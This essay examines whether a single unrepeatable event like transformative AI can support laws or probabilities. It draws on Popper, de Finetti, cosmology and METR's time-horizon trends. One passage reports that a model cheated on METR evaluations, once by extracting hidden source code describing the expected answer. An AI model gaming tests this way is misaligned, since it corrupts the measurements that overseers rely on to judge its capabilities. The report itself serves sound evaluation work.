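# Generalising from a single unrepeatable event: the case of transformative AI

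## What can be learned from an event that happens once

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would have an effect on the world at least comparable to the industrial revolution's. If it arrives, it will arrive once, so forecasters have no past arrivals to show how such events usually go. An early argument over what to do about this took place in October 2005 on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in the long-term future of technology.

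The economist Robin Hanson's *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) opens with a quoted passage in which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers summarise work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on two ways of forecasting. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details and causes of the case at hand, including people's intentions, the obstacles they face and the direction of current trends. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets those details aside and works from the record of similar cases.

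Suppose a builder promises to finish a house extension in twelve weeks. He has taken an inside view, adding up three weeks for the foundations, four for the walls, two for the roof and three for the fittings. His customer takes an outside view. She asks about the last twenty extensions in the neighbourhood, learns that fifteen ran late and that the typical one took eighteen weeks, and forecasts eighteen weeks. Those twenty extensions are her reference class, the set of past cases to which she assigns the new one. The base rate of lateness, or how often it occurred within that class, is fifteen in twenty. The builder knows far more about this house than she does, but his forecast may still be worse because it leaves out every delay he has not thought of.

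Kahneman and Dan Lovallo held that the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate when people apply both with equal skill. Hanson asked whether the same error affects forecasts of technology. People may overestimate technical change, he suggested, because they imagine the particular process that will produce an innovation instead of looking up how long similar innovations have taken.

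Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005), replying in the same thread, raised the case of AI, which Hanson had not singled out, and denied that the method could work there. An outside view, he wrote, needs data that are nearly independent and identically distributed, like repeated rolls of one die, where no roll affects another and the die stays the same. He thought no past situation resembled the arrival of AI closely enough to supply such data, and that people who offer analogies instead tend to choose them after deciding what the answer ought to be. His later essay *The Outside View's Domain* illustrates the same complaint with Plato's argument that the living must come from the dead because waking comes from sleep, which works only for a reader who already grants that death is like sleep.

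Hanson answered that a comparison can be useful without meeting so strict a standard. For the hard case, he proposed a reference class of all the occasions on which someone predicted an event and said that nothing earlier was like it. One could count how many of those events happened and check how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had picked this class with the question already in mind and a fair idea of what the data would show. He asked why Hanson had not picked predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in "n". No existing source listed the instances either, so whoever compiled them would have to decide what counted, and would remember the cases that suited the thesis. Yudkowsky held that an outside view exists only where one can learn, from a statistical paper or an expert, what happened the last dozen times somebody tried much the same thing.

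In his last message of the exchange, Hanson held that a statistician can analyse any dataset, and that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on them. He again quoted Kahneman and Lovallo, on people's habit of treating important decisions as unique even when they have information that could support an outside view. Yudkowsky disputed that such information exists for AI. The evidence in the passages Hanson quoted, such as the overconfidence of entrepreneurs entering a crowded market, comes from situations with many precedents, so it cannot show how well a crude reference class performs where the precedents are in doubt. Yudkowsky accepted that the lack of an outside view for AI would not make the inside view any good, and he thought that anyone who put a quantitative prediction on the date was stuck.

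Neither man persuaded the other. Their disagreement raises the wider question of whether one event of this kind can support general laws or usable probabilities, or whether we can only describe it.

### Three senses of "unrepeatable"

Forecasts of "AI" often concern different things, so the event needs a definition. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes it loosely as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and concentrates on systems that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) instead defines artificial general intelligence by what a system can do, namely most economically valuable work at or above human level. The choice of definition can move a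 date by decades. In a large expert survey cited in that paper, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In this report, "the transition" means the arrival of transformative AI, treated as one historical event.

People who call the transition to transformative AI unrepeatable may mean that it happens only once, that nothing similar has happened before, or that nobody could undo a failure. An event can have any one of these properties without the other two.

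The 2024 Paris Olympics happened only once, but earlier Games were close precedents, and a badly run Olympics in Paris would not have stopped Los Angeles from hosting in 2028. Wilhelm Röntgen had no similar precedent when he took the first X-ray photographs in 1895, but he could take another the same afternoon, and a failed exposure wasted only a plate. People have made millions of parachute jumps, and insurers can consult the accident statistics, but a jumper whose main and reserve parachutes both fail does not get a second attempt.

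Each property limits learning in a different way. When an event happens only once, nobody can observe how often it turns out one way or the other, and without a similar precedent, nobody can estimate that frequency from other events. Irreversibility removes the chance to learn from one's own mistake, though the parachutist can still get statistics from other people's jumps. In *The Proactionary Principle*, a thread on the same mailing list a month later, Yudkowsky (2005) applied this to humanity as a whole, comparing the species to a person who does not age but can still die in an accident. Regulators who approve a harmful drug can count the deaths and do better next time because humanity survives the error, but extinction must not happen even once. A survivor's record is also misleading in such cases, because a species that had died out would have left nobody to record the fact. This is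 a selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes would have left no observers.

The transition to transformative AI happens only once by definition. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether it has a similar precedent, and whether its failure would be irreversible depends on the kind of failure. These are three separate properties, so showing that the transition has one of them does not settle whether it has the others.

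### Laws, trends and descriptions

A law is a general statement of what follows whenever certain conditions hold. For example, pure water at sea-level pressure boils whenever it reaches 100°C. A trend is a statement that something has moved in one direction in a given place over a given period. A singular statement reports one fact, such as the size of the world economy in 1900.

A law justifies a prediction about any new case that meets its conditions, but a trend alone does not, because it may not continue. A forecaster can also often find more than one trend in the same history. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for over two centuries, which suggests that it will keep growing at about that rate. But Karnofsky points out that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of economic history, and anyone who projects that acceleration forward will predict a very different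 century. A forecaster cannot choose between these trends from the growth record alone, and also needs to know what caused the growth and whether that cause still operates.

In an 1894 address at the University of Strasbourg, the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband supplied the standard terms for the difference between seeking laws and describing single cases. Nomothetic sciences look for laws and treat the individual thing as an example of a type, while idiographic sciences try to describe one thing in its individuality. His contemporary Wilhelm Dilthey had separated the human sciences from the natural ones by the kind of experience they rest on. Windelband thought this was a mistake and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Windelband* explains, distinguished the sciences by their aims rather than their objects. The same object can therefore be studied in both ways. A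 historian might reconstruct the last day of Pompeii, while a volcanologist uses the same eruption to test a model of ash columns. Windelband added that the historian depends on nomothetic science for general knowledge of causes.

He did not always keep to this. The encyclopedia entry notes that he tended to use "idiographic" and "historical" interchangeably, which suggests that historical events belong by nature to the describing sciences. On his stricter view they do not, so calling the transition a unique historical event does not settle whether laws apply to it.

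Tetlock and Mellers use Windelband's terms in the passage that started the 2005 exchange, calling the inside view "unrepentantly idiographic" and the outside view "adamantly nomothetic". The terms fit the two views only loosely. A base rate is not a law, since the customer cannot infer from fifteen late extensions in twenty what must follow under any stated conditions. And the builder relies on laws when he allows a certain number of days for concrete to set. So a person may reject every reference class for the transition and still think that general laws govern it.

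### Probability for a single case

Forecasters usually express their views of the transition as probabilities. In 2021, Karnofsky gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. These are single-case probabilities, which apply to one event rather than to a repeatable kind of event. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether such probabilities mean anything.

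The mathematician Richard von Mises held that a single event has no probability. He defined probability as a limiting frequency, the value that the fraction of repetitions with a given outcome approaches as the number of repetitions grows without end. "This coin has a probability of one half of landing heads" is then a statement about an endless series of tosses. Von Mises would not assign a probability to the claim that Napoleon was a real person and not a solar myth, and he held that "probability of death" has no meaning for an individual, however much a doctor knows about that individual's health.

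In a review of von Mises, Broad (1937) considered a Mr Smith who has just turned 40 and wants to know his chance of reaching 41. Von Mises defined probability as a frequency in a series, which makes the question meaningless. He had defended this result by saying that Smith is an Englishman, a European and a human being, that the survival statistics differ for each group, and that nothing singles out one of them. Broad replied, correctly, that this argument bears on a different point. If probability is only a frequency in a series, Smith has no probability of reaching 41, even if all the statistics agree. Conflicting statistics are a practical difficulty that people who reject the definition also face. The customer with the extension faces this difficulty as soon as she learns that her house stands on a slope and that only four of the twenty did.

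The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti took the opposite view. He held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, shown by the bets they would accept. Someone who gives the transition a 50% chance of happening by 2060 regards 50 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it does. De Finetti's main requirement was coherence, meaning that the prices must not commit the buyer to a certain loss. Someone who pays 60 pence for that ticket and 60 pence for one that pays £1 if the transition does not happen by 2060 spends £1.20 and gets back £1 either way.

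On this account Karnofsky's figures are meaningful. But coherence is a weak requirement, since one person can say 5% and another 95% and both be coherent. If they disagreed about a coin, a long run of tosses would bring their estimates together. The transition offers no such run, so much depends on the first-trial probability, the chance of success that each assigns to the first attempt before observing any. De Finetti's definition allows such a number but gives little help in choosing it. In *Interpretations of Probability*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2002) suggests that these interpretations are better seen as analyses of various concepts of probability. The word "probability" could then refer to both frequency and degree of belief, but the practical problem of choosing the number would remain.

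The physicist Appleby, in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, argues that von Mises's side also needs single-case probabilities. Anyone who infers a coin's long-run behaviour from a finite number of tosses assumes that the chance of heads is the same on every toss, which requires each toss to have a chance of heads. Appleby also shows when a single observation is informative. Alice spins a roulette wheel once and gets 11. If she has no idea what sort of wheel it is, she learns almost nothing and cannot conclude that it is fair. But if she knows that only two kinds are on sale, a fair wheel with 37 numbers and a trick wheel that always stops at 10, the same spin proves that hers is fair. If it had stopped at 10, and she had thought the two kinds equally likely beforehand, the odds would have been 37 to 1 in favour of the trick wheel, a probability of about 97%.

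What Alice can learn from one spin therefore depends on how far she had already narrowed the possibilities. This is a more hopeful answer than von Mises's, but nobody has a list of the possible kinds of AI transition, so anyone who wants to learn from a single one must narrow the possibilities using some other source. In Appleby's example, a hundred tosses of a coin are also mathematically equivalent to one spin of a wheel with 2<sup>100</sup> sectors, so whether an observer has seen one trial or a hundred depends partly on how the observer divides up the record.

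### Five views and three points of dispute

Karl Popper held that a single history can show trends but cannot yield laws. An opposing view is that scientists regularly explain unique objects by applying laws they have established by studying other things. Hanson and other forecasters take their base rates from earlier inventions and earlier changes in the rate of economic growth. Their critics hold that no reference class is the right one and that each side picks the class that favours it, which Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. A fifth view takes human evolution, rather than anything in the history of technology, as the closest precedent.

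These views differ on three points. The first is how well generalisations from a single specimen have held up in other sciences, especially when astronomers knew only one planetary system and biologists only one biosphere. The second is whether the transition to transformative AI is one trial or many, and whether it includes a critical try, an attempt whose failure prevents any further attempt. The third is how accurate past forecasts of AI have been.

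## The view that a single history gives trends but no laws

Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*, published in three parts in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957, argues against the belief that laws govern the whole course of history and that a social scientist who discovers them can forecast where history is going. Popper called this belief historicism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he traced it through Plato, Hegel and Marx and blamed it for helping to produce totalitarian politics. His argument applies to anyone who finds a pattern in one course of events and calls it a law, whether or not politics is involved.

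### One caterpillar

Popper held that the evolution of life on earth and the development of a human society are each a single historical process. Many laws operate within each process, including those of mechanics, chemistry and heredity, but a description of the whole process is a singular statement, not a law. In the passages quoted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, Popper accepted that someone might correctly guess a universal law from one instance. But he denied that scientists could take the guess seriously before testing it on new instances, which an observer of only one process does not have. He argued that watching a single caterpillar, however carefully, will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly.

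An entomologist can predict that a caterpillar will become a butterfly because she has seen other caterpillars. Popper's argument therefore applies only to someone who has no evidence beyond the single case, and it leaves open whether we are in that position with the history of AI.

He also claimed that observing one process cannot help us foresee its future at all, which is too strong. Someone who weighs the caterpillar every morning can forecast tomorrow's weight fairly well. But the weights give no hint of the pupa, so the forecasts will be most wrong when the caterpillar pupates, which is when they matter most.

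### Trends and their conditions

Popper's next step rests on his account of explanation, which Carl Hempel also defended and applied to history. On this account, to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from universal laws and initial conditions, which are the particular facts of the case. Popper's example is a thread that breaks. The laws are that every thread of a given structure snaps above a certain weight, and that for one particular structure this weight is one pound. The initial conditions are that this thread has that structure and that somebody hung two pounds on it.

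Trends depend on initial conditions too, and people who project them tend to forget this. Marx observed a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, such as machines and factories. Popper replied that this trend was unlikely to continue in a rapidly shrinking population, and that the population might shrink for non-economic reasons. He called trends that people treat as unconditional "absolute trends", and thought that believing in them was the central mistake of historicism. To avoid this mistake, he suggested trying to imagine the conditions under which a favourite trend would disappear.

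This leaves room for a good deal of forecasting. Popper accepted that a trend can be explained, and that it lasts as long as the conditions that explain it. Suppose a reservoir has been rising by two centimetres a day. An engineer who knows that more water flows in than out can project next month's level, provided that the rain keeps up and nobody opens the sluice. Popper regarded this kind of conditional prediction as legitimate science. A villager who has only watched the level rise may give the same figure, but he doesn't know which conditions it depends on, so he can't tell when it no longer holds.

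### The argument from future knowledge

Popper came to think that these points showed historicism to be a poor method without refuting it. In the preface to the 1957 book he offered a refutation in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
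4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, a social science that would forecast history as theoretical physics forecasts the motion of bodies.
5. Therefore historicists have misconceived their basic aim, and historicism collapses.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. The usual defence is that anyone who could predict today what we shall discover tomorrow would already know it today. A physicist in 1900 could not have predicted the content of general relativity without working out the theory. This defence works even if the universe is deterministic, because people would still be unable to state a theory that nobody had thought of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, connects the argument with Popper's belief that the universe is not deterministic.

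The defence applies to predictions of what people will discover, but it is much weaker against forecasts of how fast they will make discoveries. The head of a patent office can estimate how many applications will arrive next year without knowing any of the inventions. People can also predict some effects of a discovery before anyone makes it. Doctors in 1940 could say that an effective polio vaccine would prevent a great deal of paralysis, although nobody knew how to make one. The third step therefore follows only for the parts of history that depend on what people discover, and even there it does not rule out predicting the effects of discoveries whose purpose people can describe in advance.

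Popper can reply that the rate of discovery depends partly on what is discovered. A new instrument or method can speed up every later discovery in a field, and a forecaster who projects the old rate assumes that nobody will invent one. This is a fair point, but it makes the forecast conditional rather than impossible, and Popper allowed conditional forecasts.

His argument therefore applies more strongly to some forecasts of transformative AI than to others. Someone can estimate when AI systems will be able to do most scientific work without knowing how engineers will build them, because the estimate concerns a rate and a capability. The argument applies more strongly to descriptions of the decades afterwards. If Karnofsky is right that such systems would do essentially all the work behind scientific progress, knowledge would grow faster, and more of history would depend on discoveries that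 nobody can yet state.

### Laws of limited scope

The Russian philosopher Rozov (1997) accepted Popper's distinction between laws and trends, and proposed treating it as a rule for how not to construct a theory of history. But he disputed Popper's demand that a law hold at all times and places. Popper thought it bad science to explain the trends of a historical period by "laws" valid only within that period. Rozov replied that natural scientists do something similar. Light spreads differently in a crystal, a liquid and a gas, so the laws governing its spread in a given place change when ice there melts and the water evaporates. Popper could answer that universal laws of optics hold throughout and that the medium is one of their variables. Rozov granted this in principle, but said that practising scientists never make deductions from the most abstract laws. Borrowing a term from the sociologist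 Robert Merton, he defended "middle-range" laws, which hold, and can be tested, within stated limits.

Popper had also argued that any universal laws at work in history are too trivial to be worth stating. In his example, Giordano Bruno died because the Inquisition burned him, and the law is that living things die in intense heat. He explained the partition of Poland in 1772 by the law that the larger army wins if all else is equal. Rozov thought that Popper found only trivial laws because he had picked dull questions, and noted that countless people before Galileo had watched bodies fall and seen only trivialities. Rozov's better question about Poland was when powerful neighbours gain more by leaving a weak state independent than by dividing it. He cited the sociologist Randall Collins, who explained long cycles of expansion and contraction in Chinese, European and Russian geopolitics by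 the repeated action of a few simple laws.

Rozov's case is good but limited. He conceded that the difficulty of measuring social and historical quantities was Popper's most serious argument, and that theoretical history had few, if any, fully verified results. He also held that each type of social system has its own laws, so a theorist needs a more general model to explain the transition from one type to the next. Transformative AI would be such a transition. Laws that hold within industrial societies may fail during it, and forecasters lack the more general model needed to explain it.

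### Scaling laws and the time horizon

Research on AI supplies an example of each kind of statement. A scaling law is an equation relating how well a model performs to the resources that went into training it. One common form is

L = c + aC<sup>−b</sup>

where L is the loss (the model's error when it predicts the next piece of a text), C is the compute, or number of arithmetic operations used in training, and a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes. The constant c is the error that no amount of compute removes. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the removable part of the error by about 11%, and ten thousand times as much cuts it by about 37%.

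Anyone who can afford another training run can test such an equation. OpenAI described one such test in its 2023 technical report on the language model GPT-4. Its researchers fitted an equation of this form to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, used it to predict GPT-4's final loss soon after training began, and found the prediction accurate. This meets Popper's requirement that a law be tested on a new instance. The equation is a middle-range law in Rozov's sense, because researchers who change the model's design, data or training method may have to estimate the constants again.

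A scaling law is conditional in another way. It predicts the loss for a given amount of compute, but not whether anyone will pay for that compute. It also doesn't predict which jobs a model with a lower loss can do, or how the economy would respond. Forecasters interested in jobs have relied more on a different measure.

METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They run the model on every task and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. A simple version of the curve is

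p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

where t is the human time, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty and not how long the model works, since models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Nor is success at a given length a matter of chance from one attempt to the next. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

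METR found that the time horizons of leading models rose roughly exponentially with release date. This is a trend in Popper's sense. There has been only one sequence of leading models, built by a few companies under the same market conditions, and nobody can rerun the years since 2019 with less money or fewer researchers. The passage of time also doesn't lengthen the horizons by itself, since a company that trained nothing for a year would have the same models at the end of it.

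A good fit to past data cannot establish a law. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. But METR noted that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The record so far is compatible with both curves, which lead to very different forecasts.

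### Three dates for a working month

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger collection of tasks. The longest horizon in its table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. Suppose we want to know when a model will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is about 31 times as long, so the horizon must double about five times. The wait is therefore about five times the doubling time, and METR's table has three doubling times to choose from.

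| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 440 days | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 650 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 980 days | July 2028 |

METR's original 2025 paper put the long-run doubling time at 207 days, which makes the wait about 1,030 days and moves the last date to September 2028. All these dates come from one history and the same arithmetic, but they differ by more than a year and a half.

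Each projection assumes different conditions. The first requires that whatever sped up progress after 2024 keeps operating at full strength. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results and works best where software can check them. If companies started by using a small share of their compute on it and quickly raised that share, the increase must eventually stop, because the share cannot pass 100%. The slowest projection assumes that the recent speed is temporary and that conditions will return to their average since 2019. The middle projection combines the two periods, and it is hard to name causes that would produce it.

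A forecaster can also identify a cause correctly but misjudge its effect. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, with time horizons of perhaps eight hours by that August. The increase took place, but the very large jump did not follow. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Explaining a trend requires a law that connects the condition to the result, and nobody has a law that gives the time horizon from the amount of reinforcement learning.

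The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 89 days, AI would reach the month-long task after about 335 days if the upper end is right and about 520 if the lower end is right. This six-month range is much smaller than the range produced by the choice of trend. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates. A starting value one fifth lower would delay the three dates by one to two months.

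The doubling time depends on the tasks as well as the models. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) checked another source of error, the measurements of how long people took on the tasks, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. He could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time. The growth rate is therefore more robust than any single horizon, but only for a fixed collection of tasks.

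### Measurements since January 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, gave METR a chance to test the three projections. The projected horizon by then was about 10 hours on the fastest trend, 8 on the middle one and 7 on the slowest. METR's estimate was 12 hours, closest to the fastest projection, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around it ran from 5 to 66 hours. All three projections fall inside that interval, so the result could not be used to distinguish between them. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to locate its limit.

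People revised their forecasts anyway, and with some reason. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, when the long-run trend implied just under 20. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

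In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the projection in the table above is beyond that limit. Going from 320 minutes to 16 hours takes only 1.6 doublings, and METR could not have confirmed or refuted the other 3.4 with those tasks. A year after the starting point, the three trends imply horizons of about 93, 37 and 19 hours. These are far enough apart to tell which trend was right, but all of them are above the 16-hour limit.

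Cheating by models makes the results even harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) reported that its measurement for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. It had detected more of these attempts than in any other public model tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A trend in successes continues only if researchers keep counting the same thing as a success.

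METR published a broader set of tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

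Records of ordinary work inside AI companies also suggest that the trend is narrower than it looks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) succeed at research tasks. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By this estimate, the agents still failed at slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, many months after METR's chart had passed 12 hours. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one.

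The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used a stricter standard of 80% success and calculated a horizon of about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Extrapolations based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also found that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This matters more than the gap itself, because a constant gap would only delay the projected dates by a few doublings.

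### A trend that may change its own conditions

All three projections in the table assume a constant doubling time. That assumption fails if AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, because the trend then changes one of the conditions it depends on. Popper accepted that the conditions behind a trend may themselves be trends, and complained that historicists could not imagine a change in the conditions of change.

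METR looked for evidence of this inside Anthropic and published its results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, four researchers worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, and METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own models in research. It ruled out more computing power as the explanation, and thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it for so long.

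Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much came from AI. Spending and help from AI both fit the past curve as explanations, but they lead to different forecasts. The fast trend will last only while budgets keep growing at the same pace if spending is the main cause, whereas if help from AI is the main cause, each better model may shorten the wait for the next and the doubling time could fall below 89 days.

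Choosing between them requires detailed evidence about what sped up the work, and outsiders have little of it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that even those who saw this material could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the material could help competitors speed up their own research. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

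## The view that a unique object can be explained by general laws

Cosmologists have only one universe to study, and they cannot rerun it. They have still worked out its age, how fast it is expanding and roughly what it contains, mostly by applying laws that physicists established on much smaller things. This offers a way around Popper's objection, because laws from elsewhere may explain a single history even if nobody can draw a law from it.

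### What a single universe rules out

The difficulty of having only one specimen is set out most fully by Ellis (2008), in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*. He draws four conclusions from the uniqueness of the universe:

1. Nobody can experiment on the universe, because nobody can run it again from the same or different starting conditions.
2. Nobody can compare it with other universes.
3. The idea of a law of physics that applies to only one object is questionable.
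4. The idea of probability is problematic when only one object exists.

Ellis doubts that a law can cover a single object because physicists normally test a law on a set of objects that should all obey it, varying the starting conditions and checking that the law still holds. With one universe, they can only check that a proposed law is consistent with what they see, and many different laws might pass that check.

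Ellis doubts the use of probability in arguments such as the claim that the constants of physics are "fine-tuned" for life, meaning that they allow life but were very unlikely to do so. The claim assumes that the constants could have been different and that each alternative has a definite probability. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief can assign these probabilities, but Ellis points out that they depend on what that person assumed before doing any physics. Forecasters have the same difficulty when they choose a first-trial probability for the transition to transformative AI.

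Ellis does not extend all four conclusions to other unique things. A geologist cannot experiment on the Rio Grande either, but she can compare it with other rivers. He treats something as unique in the way the universe is only if it happens just once anywhere, and he counts distant planets as a class even if no telescope will ever reach them. By this rule, the transition to transformative AI is not unique in that way if any other civilisation has gone through one. That would not help a forecaster on earth, who needs cases she can observe.

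Ćirković's *Laudatores Temporis Acti, or Why Cosmology is Alive and Well* answers the astronomer Disney, who had denied that cosmology was a proper science, partly because there is only one universe. Ćirković replies that the same reasoning would rule out geology, which has only one Earth to study, as well as evolutionary biology, archaeology and history. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that unique objects are beyond science, but it does not show that scientists can answer every question about such an object.

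### Laws and starting conditions

In 1948 the cosmologist Hermann Bondi raised a different doubt. Someone who throws a ball many times can separate the law from the starting conditions, because gravity bends the path in the same way on every throw while the speed and angle vary. If there had been only one throw, nobody could tell which features of the path had to occur and which just happened to. Bondi thought the universe was like that single throw, and he found it absurd to distinguish between states that are impossible for it and states that are possible but never occurred.

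Bondi and Thomas Gold responded with the steady-state theory, which removed the need for starting conditions by assuming that the universe has always looked much the same on the largest scale. This assumption led to definite predictions, and Smeenk recounts in *Philosophical Aspects of Cosmology* how they failed. Astronomers counted too many distant radio sources for the theory to be right. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation from all over the sky that cosmologists interpret as a remnant of a hot early universe. Most cosmologists then gave up the steady state. They had refuted a general theory of a unique object by observing parts of it that nobody had observed when Bondi and Gold proposed the theory.

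The philosopher Milton Munitz distinguished laws of the universe from laws of the things in it. Roger Penrose later proposed a law of the first kind, roughly that one type of curvature in spacetime was zero at the big bang. Such a law would apply only once, and Munitz held that a law is useful because it covers many instances. He concluded that cosmologists should describe the history of the universe rather than look for laws of it.

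Smeenk, in *The Logic of Cosmology Revisited*, accepts the distinction but calls the demand for many instances a "red herring". To calculate the path of Mars from Newton's laws, an astronomer has to add the relevant masses and forces, which gives an equation that fits the path approximately. Adding the pull of Jupiter should improve the fit, and adding the other planets should improve it further. Each step tests Newton's laws, although there is only one Mars. The laws can fail such a test, as they did for Mercury, where astronomers could not remove an error of 43 seconds of arc per century until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

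People can keep learning from a unique object until they have seen all of it, but they need a law to start with. No law comparable to gravity underlies the trend in METR's time horizons, so a forecaster whose projection is wrong cannot calculate which neglected factor to add.

### Extrapolation and its checks

Bondi described cosmology as a large workshop in which scientists assemble equipment out of laws verified on earth. This method requires extrapolating very far. Cosmologists apply general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to distances about a hundred trillion times greater than those of its most precise tests.

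The physicist Lee Smolin objects that this leads to a dilemma. Any test of a law on one part of the universe ignores the influence of everything else, so it tests only an approximation. A law that ignores nothing must cover the whole universe, which is a single case. Smeenk and Benétreau-Dupin (2017), in *The Cosmos As Involving Local Laws and Inconceivable without Them*, reply that physicists can treat the isolation of a system as provisional. They can start with the solar system, then allow for the galaxy around it, and correct their description at each step without ever reaching a final one. But Smeenk and Benétreau-Dupin accept that this works only because large-scale conditions hardly affect local physics. If gravity in the solar system depended on how fast the universe was expanding, anyone who applied laws tested here to a region with a different expansion rate would get wrong results.

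Forecasters who use laws from economics run the same risk, because economists have only studied research done by people. Cosmologists can defend their extrapolations by pointing to decades of success, but nobody has observed an economy after the transition to transformative AI.

Cosmologists also check their extrapolations by measuring one quantity in several ways. Smeenk compares this with Jean Perrin's early twentieth-century case for the existence of atoms. Perrin collected estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, from phenomena as different as the jiggling of particles in water and the colour of the sky. The estimates agreed, which would have been an extraordinary coincidence if atoms did not exist. In 2005 the cosmologist James Peebles listed 13 ways of measuring the average density of matter in the universe, from the distribution of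 galaxies to the bending of light. The agreement among such measurements is the best evidence for the standard model of cosmology, although some discrepancies remain.

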